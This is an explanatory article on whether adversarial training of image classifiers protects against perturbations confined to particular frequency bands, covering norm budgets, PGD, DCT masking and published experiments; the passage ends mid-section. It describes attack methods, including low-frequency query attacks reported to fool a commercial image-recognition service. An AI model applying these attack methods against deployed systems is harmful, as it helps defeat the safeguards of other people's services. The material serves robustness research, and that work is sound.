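# Does adversarial training protect against perturbations concentrated in particular frequency bands?

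## What are adversarial training and frequency-band perturbations?

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, harder to mislead. During training, an algorithm repeatedly searches for the small change to each image that would cause the most error, and the model learns from the changed image with its correct label. The size of a change is usually measured in pixel values, with a limit on either the change to any one value or the total change. A frequency-band perturbation is a change concentrated in a particular range of spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly it varies across the image. It may vary slowly across the whole picture, as a tint or soft shadow does, or from one pixel to the next, like film grain.

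### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard example, in which a network correctly labels a photograph "panda" but mislabels a second picture that a human cannot tell from the first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and built such images for every network they tried.

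They found that small perturbations computed against a specific network caused more errors than much larger random noise. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, they added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and 51% of the images were still labeled correctly. The noise had a typical size of 1 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The perturbations computed against the network had a typical size of about 0.06, and that network labeled none of those images correctly.

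Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linearity alone can explain adversarial examples. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can increase the sum by $\epsilon m n$ by raising pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights, so its contributions cancel on average.

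To say how large a perturbation $\delta$ is, researchers mostly use the L-p norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the three common cases in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The L0 norm, which the formula covers only as a limiting case, is the number of pixels that changed, regardless of how much. They add that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

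The norm ball is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most some limit $\epsilon$, called the attacker's budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of robust models. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, the leaderboard sets the L-infinity budget at 8/255 and the L2 budget at 0.5. For ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in a thousand classes, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

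The choice of norm matters because the L2 and L-infinity budgets each allow perturbations that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255, the L-infinity limit, produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with the L2 budget can instead change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit.

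### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss low, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is on an image $x$ with label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

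The set $S$ holds every perturbation the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for a given image and parameters. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make that highest loss low. If training ends with a low loss for every perturbation in $S$, then by definition none of them fools the model. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside $S$. Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity ball for $S$ and named richer notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for later research.

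Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the method needs a good approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues had taken a single step, adding $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image, where the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. They recomputed these examples as the model changed and mixed them equally with clean images. On MNIST, the error rate under this one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still erred on 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images, so the improvement came from searching for perturbations that raise the loss.

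Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times. In the L-infinity version, one iteration is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the current image $x^t$, moves every pixel value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then uses the projection $\Pi$ to return the result to the nearest point of the ball around the original image. For L-infinity, the projection clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of where it started. For L2, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$. Adversarial training runs this loop on each batch of images against the current parameters, then updates the parameters as usual on the perturbed batch.

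Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not find maxima with much higher loss. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they ran.

Those percentages are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Some studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images on which the attack fools the model. These studies differ on whether to count images that the model misclassified before the attack. Both measures depend on the attack used. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

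The bound can be very loose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when a model is extremely confident. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so PGD failed. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made the attack much more effective.

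Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. The first two are PGD variants that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, but it also searches only within an L-p ball.

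### Frequencies and masks

In a photograph of a man in a tweed jacket under a clear evening sky, the sky changes from pale to dark blue over hundreds of pixels, which is low spatial frequency. The weave of the jacket alternates between light and dark every pixel or two, which is high spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of patterns ranging from low to high frequency.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) finds how much of each pattern an image contains. For one colour channel $X$ of a square image with $d$ pixels on a side, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, multiply the pixels by a cosine wave $c_k$ running down the image and another, $c_l$, running across it, and add up the products:

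$$V_{k,l} = \sum_{r,s} c_k(r)\, X_{r,s}\, c_l(s), \qquad c_k(r) = N_k \cos\frac{\pi k (2r+1)}{2d}$$

Here $r$ and $s$ number the rows and columns of pixels from 0 to $d-1$. Each coefficient $V_{k,l}$ gives the strength of one cosine pattern, and patterns with small $k$ and $l$ vary slowly across the image. The coefficient at (0, 0) measures only the overall brightness. The factors $N$ scale the patterns so that the table of coefficients has the same L2 norm as the image, and an inverse transform (IDCT) recovers the image exactly.

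The Fourier transform also splits an image into waves, but its waves can shift position. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Moving a striped pattern slightly sideways changes its phases but not its amplitudes. The DCT's cosines are fixed relative to the edges of the image, so a DCT coefficient has a magnitude and a sign but no separate phase.

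In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used the Fourier transform to measure the average spectra of CIFAR-10 images and common disturbances. Most of the strength in natural images is at low frequencies. Random pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it is high-frequency compared with a photograph. Fog and contrast changes are mainly low-frequency.

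An attacker who wants a perturbation in one band transforms it, sets the unwanted coefficients to zero and transforms back. In the notation of Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, with a mask of ones and zeros doing the selection,

$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta) = \mathrm{IDCT}(\mathrm{Mask}(\mathrm{DCT}(\delta)))$$

The attack then follows the gradient of the loss at $x + \mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta)$, so it searches only the frequencies that the mask keeps. Sharma and colleagues used masks that keep low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. The random masks served as a control. They remove as many coefficients as the low-frequency mask, so comparing the two separates the effect of the band from the effect of a smaller search space. One of the low-frequency masks keeps a block of 128 by 128 coefficients out of 299 by 299, about 18.3%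 of the total. Guo and colleagues kept only one sixty-fourth, which leaves 2,352 adjustable numbers for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

The choice of norm affects how far one can compare such experiments. Deleting DCT coefficients never increases the L2 norm, so a masked perturbation stays inside an L2 ball. It can increase the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change at a single pixel. The L-infinity version of PGD also takes signs, which scatters some energy back into other frequencies. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) build the mask into each PGD step. They point out that their L2 perturbations lie strictly within the chosen band, but their L-infinity perturbations do so only approximately.

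"Low" also has no fixed meaning. Maiya and colleagues number the 64 patterns of the standard eight-by-eight DCT block and call the first 33 low. Sharma and colleagues count coefficients over the whole image, and their tightest mask, 32 by 32, would remove nothing from a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 by 32 pixels.

Frequency became an issue because early defences assumed that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, to images before classifying them in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), and stated in *SHIELD* (2018) that the noise from two strong attacks lies in the high-frequency spectrum. In 2019, low-frequency attacks by Sharma and colleagues got past leading ImageNet defences, and Maiya and colleagues later called the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise a common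 misconception.

### Which perturbations the question covers

"Perturbations concentrated in a frequency band" can mean several things, and evidence about one of them may say little about another.

In the narrowest sense, a frequency-band perturbation stays within the usual budget, and a mask confines it to a band. Every such perturbation belongs to the set $S$ of the min-max objective, so a model robust to all of $S$ would also be robust to it. But band-limited perturbations can also be large. Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models with single Fourier waves of L2 norm 4, eight times the budget on RobustBench.

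Structured perturbations follow a pattern, and many of them fall outside the L-p ball. Croce and colleagues list spatial and colour changes among the alternatives to L-p limits that researchers have studied. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range looks mild and affects only the lowest frequency, yet the change is about three times the L-infinity budget and eleven times the L2 budget. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can turn pixels along a sharp edge from black to white. The natural way to limit such perturbations is to bound the parameters of the pattern, such as the density of a fog or the reach of a warp.

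Localised perturbations, such as a printed sticker, change one small region, usually with no limit on strength. A five-by-five patch covers about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, so it is small in the L0 norm, but it can be as large as possible in the L-infinity norm. Its sharp borders spread its energy over many frequencies.

| Perturbation | What limits it | Worst-case version | Random version |
|---|---|---|---|
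| Band-limited, inside the ball | L-p budget and a frequency mask | PGD with a mask | noise with random coefficients in the band |
| Structured, often outside the ball | range of the pattern's parameters | fog whose parameters an attacker optimises | fog drawn at random |
| Localised | area | an optimised patch | a chance smudge on the lens |

The last two columns distinguish perturbations optimised against the model from random ones, a difference that applies across the rows. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) optimises the parameters of simulated fog and snow to attack the model, and compares the results with those for random versions of the same distortions. Researchers call the random kind common corruptions, and RobustBench reports average accuracy on them over types and severities. A model that withstands the worst fog in some family also withstands a random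 fog from that family, but resistance to random perturbations doesn't guarantee resistance to chosen ones. Szegedy and colleagues found that digits were still classified correctly half the time under heavy random noise, but never under a far smaller chosen perturbation.

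## When does robustness inside a norm ball cover a structured perturbation?

Whether robustness to an L-p ball covers a structured perturbation depends first on whether the perturbation lies in the ball. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a model that is provably robust to the whole ball has no guarantee outside it. The ball is only one possible set of perturbations. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines adversarial perturbations more generally, combining a goal, such as raising the loss, with a set of perturbations that the attacker may use.

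### Band-limited perturbations within the budget

Suppose an attacker must stay within the L2 budget and may use only low frequencies. The full L2 ball contains all these perturbations, so accuracy under this attack is at least as high as accuracy over the whole ball. It also can't exceed accuracy on clean images, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged.

The gap between those limits can be wide. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, used an adversarially trained ImageNet network that classified 57.9% of clean images correctly, and 35.2% under an L2 PGD attack with a budget of 3. If PGD succeeded on every image that could be fooled within that budget, accuracy under any band-limited attack with the same budget would lie between 35.2% and 57.9%. On about 23% of images, the network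 classifies the original correctly but misclassifies some perturbed version within the ball. Low-frequency perturbations alone might fool it on all of these images, which would lower accuracy as much as the unrestricted attack does.

PGD doesn't find every weakness, though, so the true figure may be below 35.2%. Araujo and colleagues call the lack of formal guarantees the main weakness of adversarial training. A masked attack with the same budget may succeed on images where the unmasked attack failed, which would show that the unmasked attack hadn't reached the worst case. Sharma and colleagues found that keeping only low frequencies raised the success rate of a one-step attack on an adversarially trained ImageNet model. With ten steps, the unrestricted attack succeeded consistently, and the mask no longer helped.

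### Sensitivity to a band

Calculus gives a rough measure of how much damage each band can do. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$, and Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the largest such change over a norm ball:

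$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Here $\|g\|_q$ is the dual norm of the gradient. For an L-infinity attack it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for an L2 attack it is the gradient's ordinary length. The increase of $\epsilon m n$ that Goodfellow and colleagues calculated is the L-infinity case for a linear unit, since the absolute values of $n$ weights with average magnitude $m$ add up to $mn$.

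Now let the attacker use only perturbations in a subspace $V$, such as a frequency band, with a budget $\eta$ that may differ from $\epsilon$. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, replace the dual norm with a restricted version:

$$\|g\|_{q;V} = \sup\{\,g \cdot z : z \in V,\ \|z\|_p \le 1\,\}$$

The worst increase in the loss is then about $\eta\,\|g\|_{q;V}$. The restricted norm never exceeds the full one, because it is a maximum over fewer perturbations. In the L2 case, it is the L2 norm of the gradient's DCT coefficients in the band. If the bands cover all frequencies without overlapping, their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the full gradient, so each band has a definite share of the gradient's energy.

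The formula also works approximately for transformations that don't simply add a pattern to the image. Xie and colleagues consider colour changes controlled by a few parameters. They differentiate the changed image with respect to each parameter, starting from the unaltered image, and let the resulting directions span $V$. (They go on to argue that robustness to colour changes and robustness to L-p attacks can conflict.)

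Adversarial training lowers the full dual norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images is the same as adding a penalty of $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_q$ to the ordinary loss. A low total limits the sensitivity of every band, since no band can be more sensitive than the whole. But the penalty doesn't have to reduce sensitivity in each band. For example, if a gradient of length 10 with a low-frequency part of length 3 became a gradient of length 5 with a low-frequency part of length 4, the total would halve while sensitivity to low frequencies rose by a third.

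If a model has no preference among frequencies, confining an attack to a frequency band should have about the same effect as confining it to a random subspace of the same dimension. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, found that when an attack is confined to a random subspace with $m$ of the $d$ dimensions, the shortest perturbation that changes the label is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. An attacker with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long. For the masks in the previous section, the factor would be about 2.3 for Sharma and colleagues' block of 128 by 128 coefficients and 8 for Guo and colleagues' one sixty-fourth. If a low-frequency attack succeeds with a much shorter perturbation than this factor predicts, the model is unusually sensitive to low frequencies.

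The result holds for linear classifiers, and for others if the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, is nearly flat. For a perturbation confined to a subspace with 1% of the input dimensions, the proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless found that the formula closely matched the behaviour of several real networks.

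A frequency band is a specific subspace, not a random one, and the distance to a classifier's decision boundary can differ greatly between subspaces of the same dimension. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and no constant term, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the distance from $x$ to the boundary within a subspace $V$ as $|w \cdot x| / \|P_V w\|_2$, where $P_V w$ is the projection of $w$ onto $V$. They trained a logistic regression model on artificial 100-dimensional data in which one direction determined the label and the rest was noise. The median distance was 2.5 along that direction, 12 within a random three-dimensional subspace, and 193 within a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the informative direction.

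### Perturbations larger than the budget

A cap on sensitivity is of little use if the attacker's budget is much larger than the one used in training. In the L2 case, if a band holds a share $s$ of the gradient's energy, then the worst increase in that band, relative to the worst increase over the trained ball, is

$$\frac{\eta\,\|g\|_{2;V}}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2} = \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\sqrt{s}$$

If 80% of the energy is at low frequencies, a low-frequency attack with budget $\epsilon$ achieves about 89% of the increase that an unrestricted attack achieves with the same budget. When the low-frequency attack's budget is $\eta = 6\epsilon$, it achieves about 5.4 times that unrestricted increase. Even an attack confined to a band with 1% of the energy exceeds the unrestricted increase once its budget is more than ten times $\epsilon$.

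These figures use a linear approximation of the loss, which is exact only for vanishingly small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it predicted their experimental results well, but a perturbation six times the training budget is far outside the region where training controlled the loss. The loss there might rise faster than the approximation predicts, or level off. A ratio of 5.4 is a reason to stop relying on the trained bound, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail.

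Some models withstand perturbations that no guarantee covers. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) reports on models trained to be provably robust in an L-infinity ball, on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images. For L2 perturbations, the proven upper bound on the error rate was above 99%, yet L2 attacks failed on many images.

Araujo and colleagues found that L-infinity training on CIFAR-10 partly protects against L2 attacks. They trained a network against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.03, then attacked it with L2 perturbations of length up to 0.8. These perturbations were well outside the trained ball, since the largest change in each averaged 0.2, more than six times the limit. The network still classified 37% of images correctly, compared with 43% under L-infinity PGD. An ordinary network scored zero under both attacks, and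 a network trained against L2 attacks scored 52% under the L2 attack. Most of the gain over an ordinary network therefore carried over to L2 attacks, although the paper describes this protection as poor.

The first-order formula suggests why. If all 3,072 entries of the gradient had the same magnitude, the gradient's L2 length would be 1/55 of the sum of their absolute values. An L2 attack of length 0.8 would then raise the loss by about half as much as the L-infinity attack used in training. The L2 attack becomes stronger relative to the L-infinity attack when the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels, because an L2 attack can change those pixels by large amounts.

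*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) builds on the fact that a linear classifier robust to both an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball is also robust to their convex hull, which includes every weighted average of a perturbation from one ball and one from the other. The classifier's score for such an average is the same average of the two scores, so it can't cross the boundary if neither of them does. For example, a linear classifier that withstands both a small amount of pixel noise and a large brightness shift also withstands half of each together. The paper only conjectures that something similar holds approximately for neural networks. The hull also adds no coverage for a model trained on one ball, since a ball already contains all averages of its members.

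### The size of common perturbations

An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing $n$ of them by the same amount $c$ gives an L2 norm of $c\sqrt{n}$, which makes some typical sizes easy to work out:

| Perturbation | L-infinity norm, in multiples of 8/255 | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 1 | 12.2 |
| Every value shifted by 0.2 | 6.4 | 77.6 |
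| 50-by-50 patch, every value changed from 0 to 1 or back | 31.9 | 86.6 |
| One colour value changed from 0 to 1 | 31.9 | 1 |

The patch covers only 5% of the pixels. Its L2 norm is at most 86.6, and is lower if the patch covers mid-grey pixels, which can change by only half the range before they become black or white.

An L2 budget of 3, like that of the ImageNet network above, covers a uniform brightness shift of just under two of the 255 steps, but it also covers a full-range change to nine colour values. Neither this budget nor an L-infinity budget of 8/255 comes close to covering a brightness shift of 0.2 or a full-strength patch.

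Uniform shifts and single-pixel changes are also opposites in frequency. A constant shift affects only the lowest frequency, because the positive and negative values of every other cosine pattern cancel when multiplied by a constant and summed over the pixels. For a shift of 0.2, the (0, 0) coefficient is 44.8 in each colour channel and all others are zero. Combining the three channels again gives an L2 norm of 77.6.

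When only one pixel changes, each DCT coefficient of the change is its size multiplied by the value of one cosine pattern at that pixel. There are no other terms to cancel this product, and most patterns aren't zero there. In the Fourier transform, the change has the same amplitude at every frequency. Waves of all frequencies are needed to add up at one point and cancel everywhere else. A mask that keeps one sixty-fourth of the Fourier coefficients therefore keeps one sixty-fourth of the energy of a single-pixel change, whichever frequencies it keeps.

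A brightness shift can far exceed the norm budget and still do little harm. For uniform shifts under the L-infinity norm, the restricted dual norm is the absolute value of the sum of the gradient's entries, so positive and negative entries cancel. The full dual norm is the sum of their magnitudes. If positive entries make up 55% of the total magnitude and negative entries 45%, a uniform shift has only a tenth of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same L-infinity size. A shift of 0.2 would then raise the loss 0.64 times as much as the worst perturbation of size 8/255. It would raise the loss more than that perturbation only if entries of one sign made up more than about 58% of the total magnitude.

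A patch attacker can avoid this cancellation by choosing separately whether to raise or lower each value. If the gradient's magnitude is spread evenly over the image, a 50-by-50 patch contains 5% of it, and multiplying by 31.9 gives up to 1.6 times the increase allowed by the same budget. The attacker can do better by placing the patch where the gradient is largest. However, a first-order estimate is very crude for changes this big.

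### Matching budgets

To claim that a model is weaker against one kind of perturbation than another, a researcher needs comparable budgets, but there is no neutral way to set them. Even the choice of norm can reverse which perturbation is larger. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 is five times as large as brightening the whole picture by 0.2 in L-infinity norm, but the brightness shift is almost 78 times as large in L2 norm.

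Simon-Gabriel and colleagues convert between norms by keeping the typical change per pixel the same. They set $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, which turns an L-infinity budget of 8/255 into an L2 budget of 12.2 for an ImageNet image. Araujo and colleagues instead give the two balls equal volume, which requires an L2 radius of about $\sqrt{2d/(\pi e)}$ times the L-infinity budget. For the same image, that gives 5.9, less than half as much.

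Even with equal volumes, the two balls contain mostly different perturbations. Araujo and colleagues prove that the fraction they share shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. By their formula, it is below one trillionth for CIFAR-10 images. However, shared volume doesn't reliably predict where attacks end up. In the experiments in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, most of the L1 ball's volume was inside the L-infinity ball, but none of the adversarial examples from L1 attacks were inside it.

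Equal volume also cannot be used to match a ball to a frequency band. A band contains only some of the dimensions of the image space, so a band-limited set has zero volume in the full space, however large its budget. Stretching the ball into an ellipsoid avoids this problem, and *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) matches volumes this way for an attack built from localised wave patterns. But equal volume fixes only the product of the ellipsoid's radii. An ellipsoid with twice the ball's radius in half of its directions and half the radius in the rest has the same volume as the ball, yet it lets the attacker go twice as far in the directions that may matter most.

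Matching perturbations by visibility is closer to the original idea of a change that people don't notice, but it requires a good model of human vision. Kouni and colleagues report a structural similarity score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the attacked image looks more like the original. Sharma and colleagues found that at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, low-frequency perturbations were visible but unrestricted ones were not. At equal visibility, the low-frequency attacker would need a smaller budget and might lose some or all of the advantage measured at equal norm.

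## Do robust models resist band-limited attacks of the same size?

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, so only experiments can show how well it protects against band-limited attacks within the budget. Two of the main studies seem to contradict each other. Sharma and colleagues concluded in 2019 that adversarially trained ImageNet defences were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended models, while Maiya and colleagues found in 2021 that adversarial training made ImageNet models more robust across the whole spectrum. Much of the disagreement is probably because they attacked different models.

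### Low-frequency attacks on ordinary networks

Interest in low frequencies grew out of the problem of attacking a network without access to its gradients. Most attackers who can only submit images and read the answers try random changes. To find which random changes work best, Guo and colleagues added noise of a fixed L2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often it fooled ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network. Noise confined to the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the DCT coefficients fooled the network far more often than noise spread over all frequencies, which fooled it least often of all the settings they tried.

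They also tested an attacker with access to gradients, using Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. The table compares the lengths of these perturbations with those expected from the previous section's rule for random subspaces. The measured lengths are square roots of the ratios between the mean squared errors that Guo and colleagues report. Success rates are for images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

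| Coefficients kept | Success rate | Length relative to unrestricted attack | Length expected for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1/64 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 1/256 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 1/1024 | 56.0% | 2.4 | 32 |

With one sixty-fourth of the coefficients, the attacker needed a perturbation only 1.6 times as long, instead of eight times, so ordinary ImageNet networks are unusually sensitive to low frequencies even without adversarial training. The last row probably makes the attack look stronger than it is, because it failed on the hardest images.

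This sensitivity lets attackers without gradients use fewer queries. The boundary attack starts from noise that the model misclassifies and moves step by step towards the original image. Drawing its random steps from low frequencies cut the number of queries by a factor of about four. The same restriction cut queries by a factor of about two for an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The low-frequency boundary attack also fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service with about 1,000 queries. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), another query attack, also samples its noise from a low-frequency subspace, with 9,408 dimensions for an image of 150,528 values.

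### Low-frequency attacks on the ImageNet defences of 2017

Sharma and colleagues tested their masked attacks on the four best defences from a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference. Each defence placed a preprocessing step in front of a group of classifiers, and all four groups included the same adversarially trained network. The researchers attacked this network alone and then with each preprocessor in front of it: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations, and a median filter. For comparison, they also attacked NASNet, an ordinary network.

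They used 1,000 images and the momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD that accumulates gradients over successive steps. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, four times the ImageNet budget on RobustBench. In every setting, the attack worked better with the low-frequency mask than with middle, high or random masks that kept the same number of coefficients, so its advantage came from the band itself and not only from a smaller search space. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same trends as the low-frequency mask.

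When the attacker had access to the target network's gradients, the low-frequency attack did about as well against the adversarially trained network as against NASNet, while the unrestricted attack did much better against NASNet. A low-frequency mask also helped when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label within ten steps at a perturbation budget of 32/255.

The clearest numbers come from transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one set of models and uses it against another. Sharma and colleagues report these success rates for ten-step attacks, with a low-frequency mask of 128 by 128 coefficients:

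| Models used to compute the perturbation | Attack | NASNet | Adversarially trained network | Same network with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary models | unrestricted | 70% | 18% | 21% |
| Three ordinary models | low-frequency | 65% | 46% | 48% |
| Three adversarially trained models | unrestricted | 19% | 13% | 5.8% |
| Three adversarially trained models | low-frequency | 62% | 60% | 60% |

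Images the models misclassified even without an attack can account for only a little of these rates, because some one-step attacks on the same images succeeded less than 4% of the time.

The claim that defended and undefended models are about equally vulnerable fits the last row of the table, where the success rates are 62% and 60%, but it fits the second row less well. There, perturbations from ordinary models fooled the adversarially trained network on 46% of images and NASNet on 65%, so the training still helped. Perturbations tend to transfer best between similar models, and two of the adversarially trained source models had received the same kind of training as the target.

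Even so, the mask raised the attack success rate against the defended network from 18% to 46% with ordinary source models and from 13% to 60% with adversarially trained ones. The denoiser, taken from the winning defence, added no protection against low-frequency attacks.

How far this result extends to other robust models depends on how the target model became robust. It was trained with ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017. This method trains on images perturbed in a single step, with many of the perturbations computed on other, fixed models. PGD training instead searches for perturbations over many steps against the current model, which makes it much harder for a model to appear robust when it isn't.

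The consistent success of the unrestricted ten-step attack supports the same conclusion, since it means the network had little real robustness at 16/255 to begin with. The network appeared robust to one-step attacks and transferred perturbations, but a low-frequency mask was enough to defeat much of that robustness. This is a serious failure for those defences, but it doesn't show that robustness over a norm ball fails to cover low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues left open whether low frequencies are inherently hard to defend or the training rarely sampled them.

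The difference in budget may explain why the two groups disagree. Maiya and colleagues used a standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 and describe low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets as imperceptible, whereas the ones at 16/255 were visible.

### A PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues attacked a better-defended model, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. They used ten steps and the same budget as in training, 8/255. The success rates here include the 12.9% of test images that the network misclassified before the attack. The last column of the table subtracts this 12.9% and compares the additional errors with those from the unrestricted attack.

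| Low-frequency coefficients kept | Share of all coefficients | Success rate | Share of the additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 (unrestricted) | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |
| 24 by 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 84% |
| 16 by 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 80% |
| 8 by 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% | 58% |
| 4 by 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 33% |

Every frequency restriction made the attack weaker. Sharma and colleagues conclude that low-frequency perturbations are a special problem only for large natural images, because a 32-by-32-pixel image lacks a rich spectrum of frequencies.

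But we should expect some drop whenever the unrestricted attack works properly, so the drop is weak evidence about the network's sensitivity to low frequencies. The last column is more informative. An attacker limited to a quarter of the coefficients still caused 80% of the additional errors, and one limited to a sixty-fourth of the coefficients caused a third of them.

If the network were equally sensitive to all frequencies, keeping one sixty-fourth of the coefficients should weaken the attack about eightfold, making it roughly as strong as an unrestricted attack with a budget of 1/255. This scaling applies to L2 perturbations, so it is only a rough guide for L-infinity. An attack that weak seems unlikely to double the error rate of a network trained at 8/255, yet the 4-by-4 attack did.

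The PGD-trained network resists low-frequency attacks of the size it trained on, though much of its remaining weakness lies at low frequencies. It classified 53.6% of images correctly against the 16-by-16 attack and 45.4% against the unrestricted one.

### Attacks on one frequency at a time

To compare the bands directly, Maiya and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, both ordinarily and adversarially, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two datasets. For ImageNet they used "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation. It repeats each batch of images several times and uses each gradient to update both the perturbation and the model.

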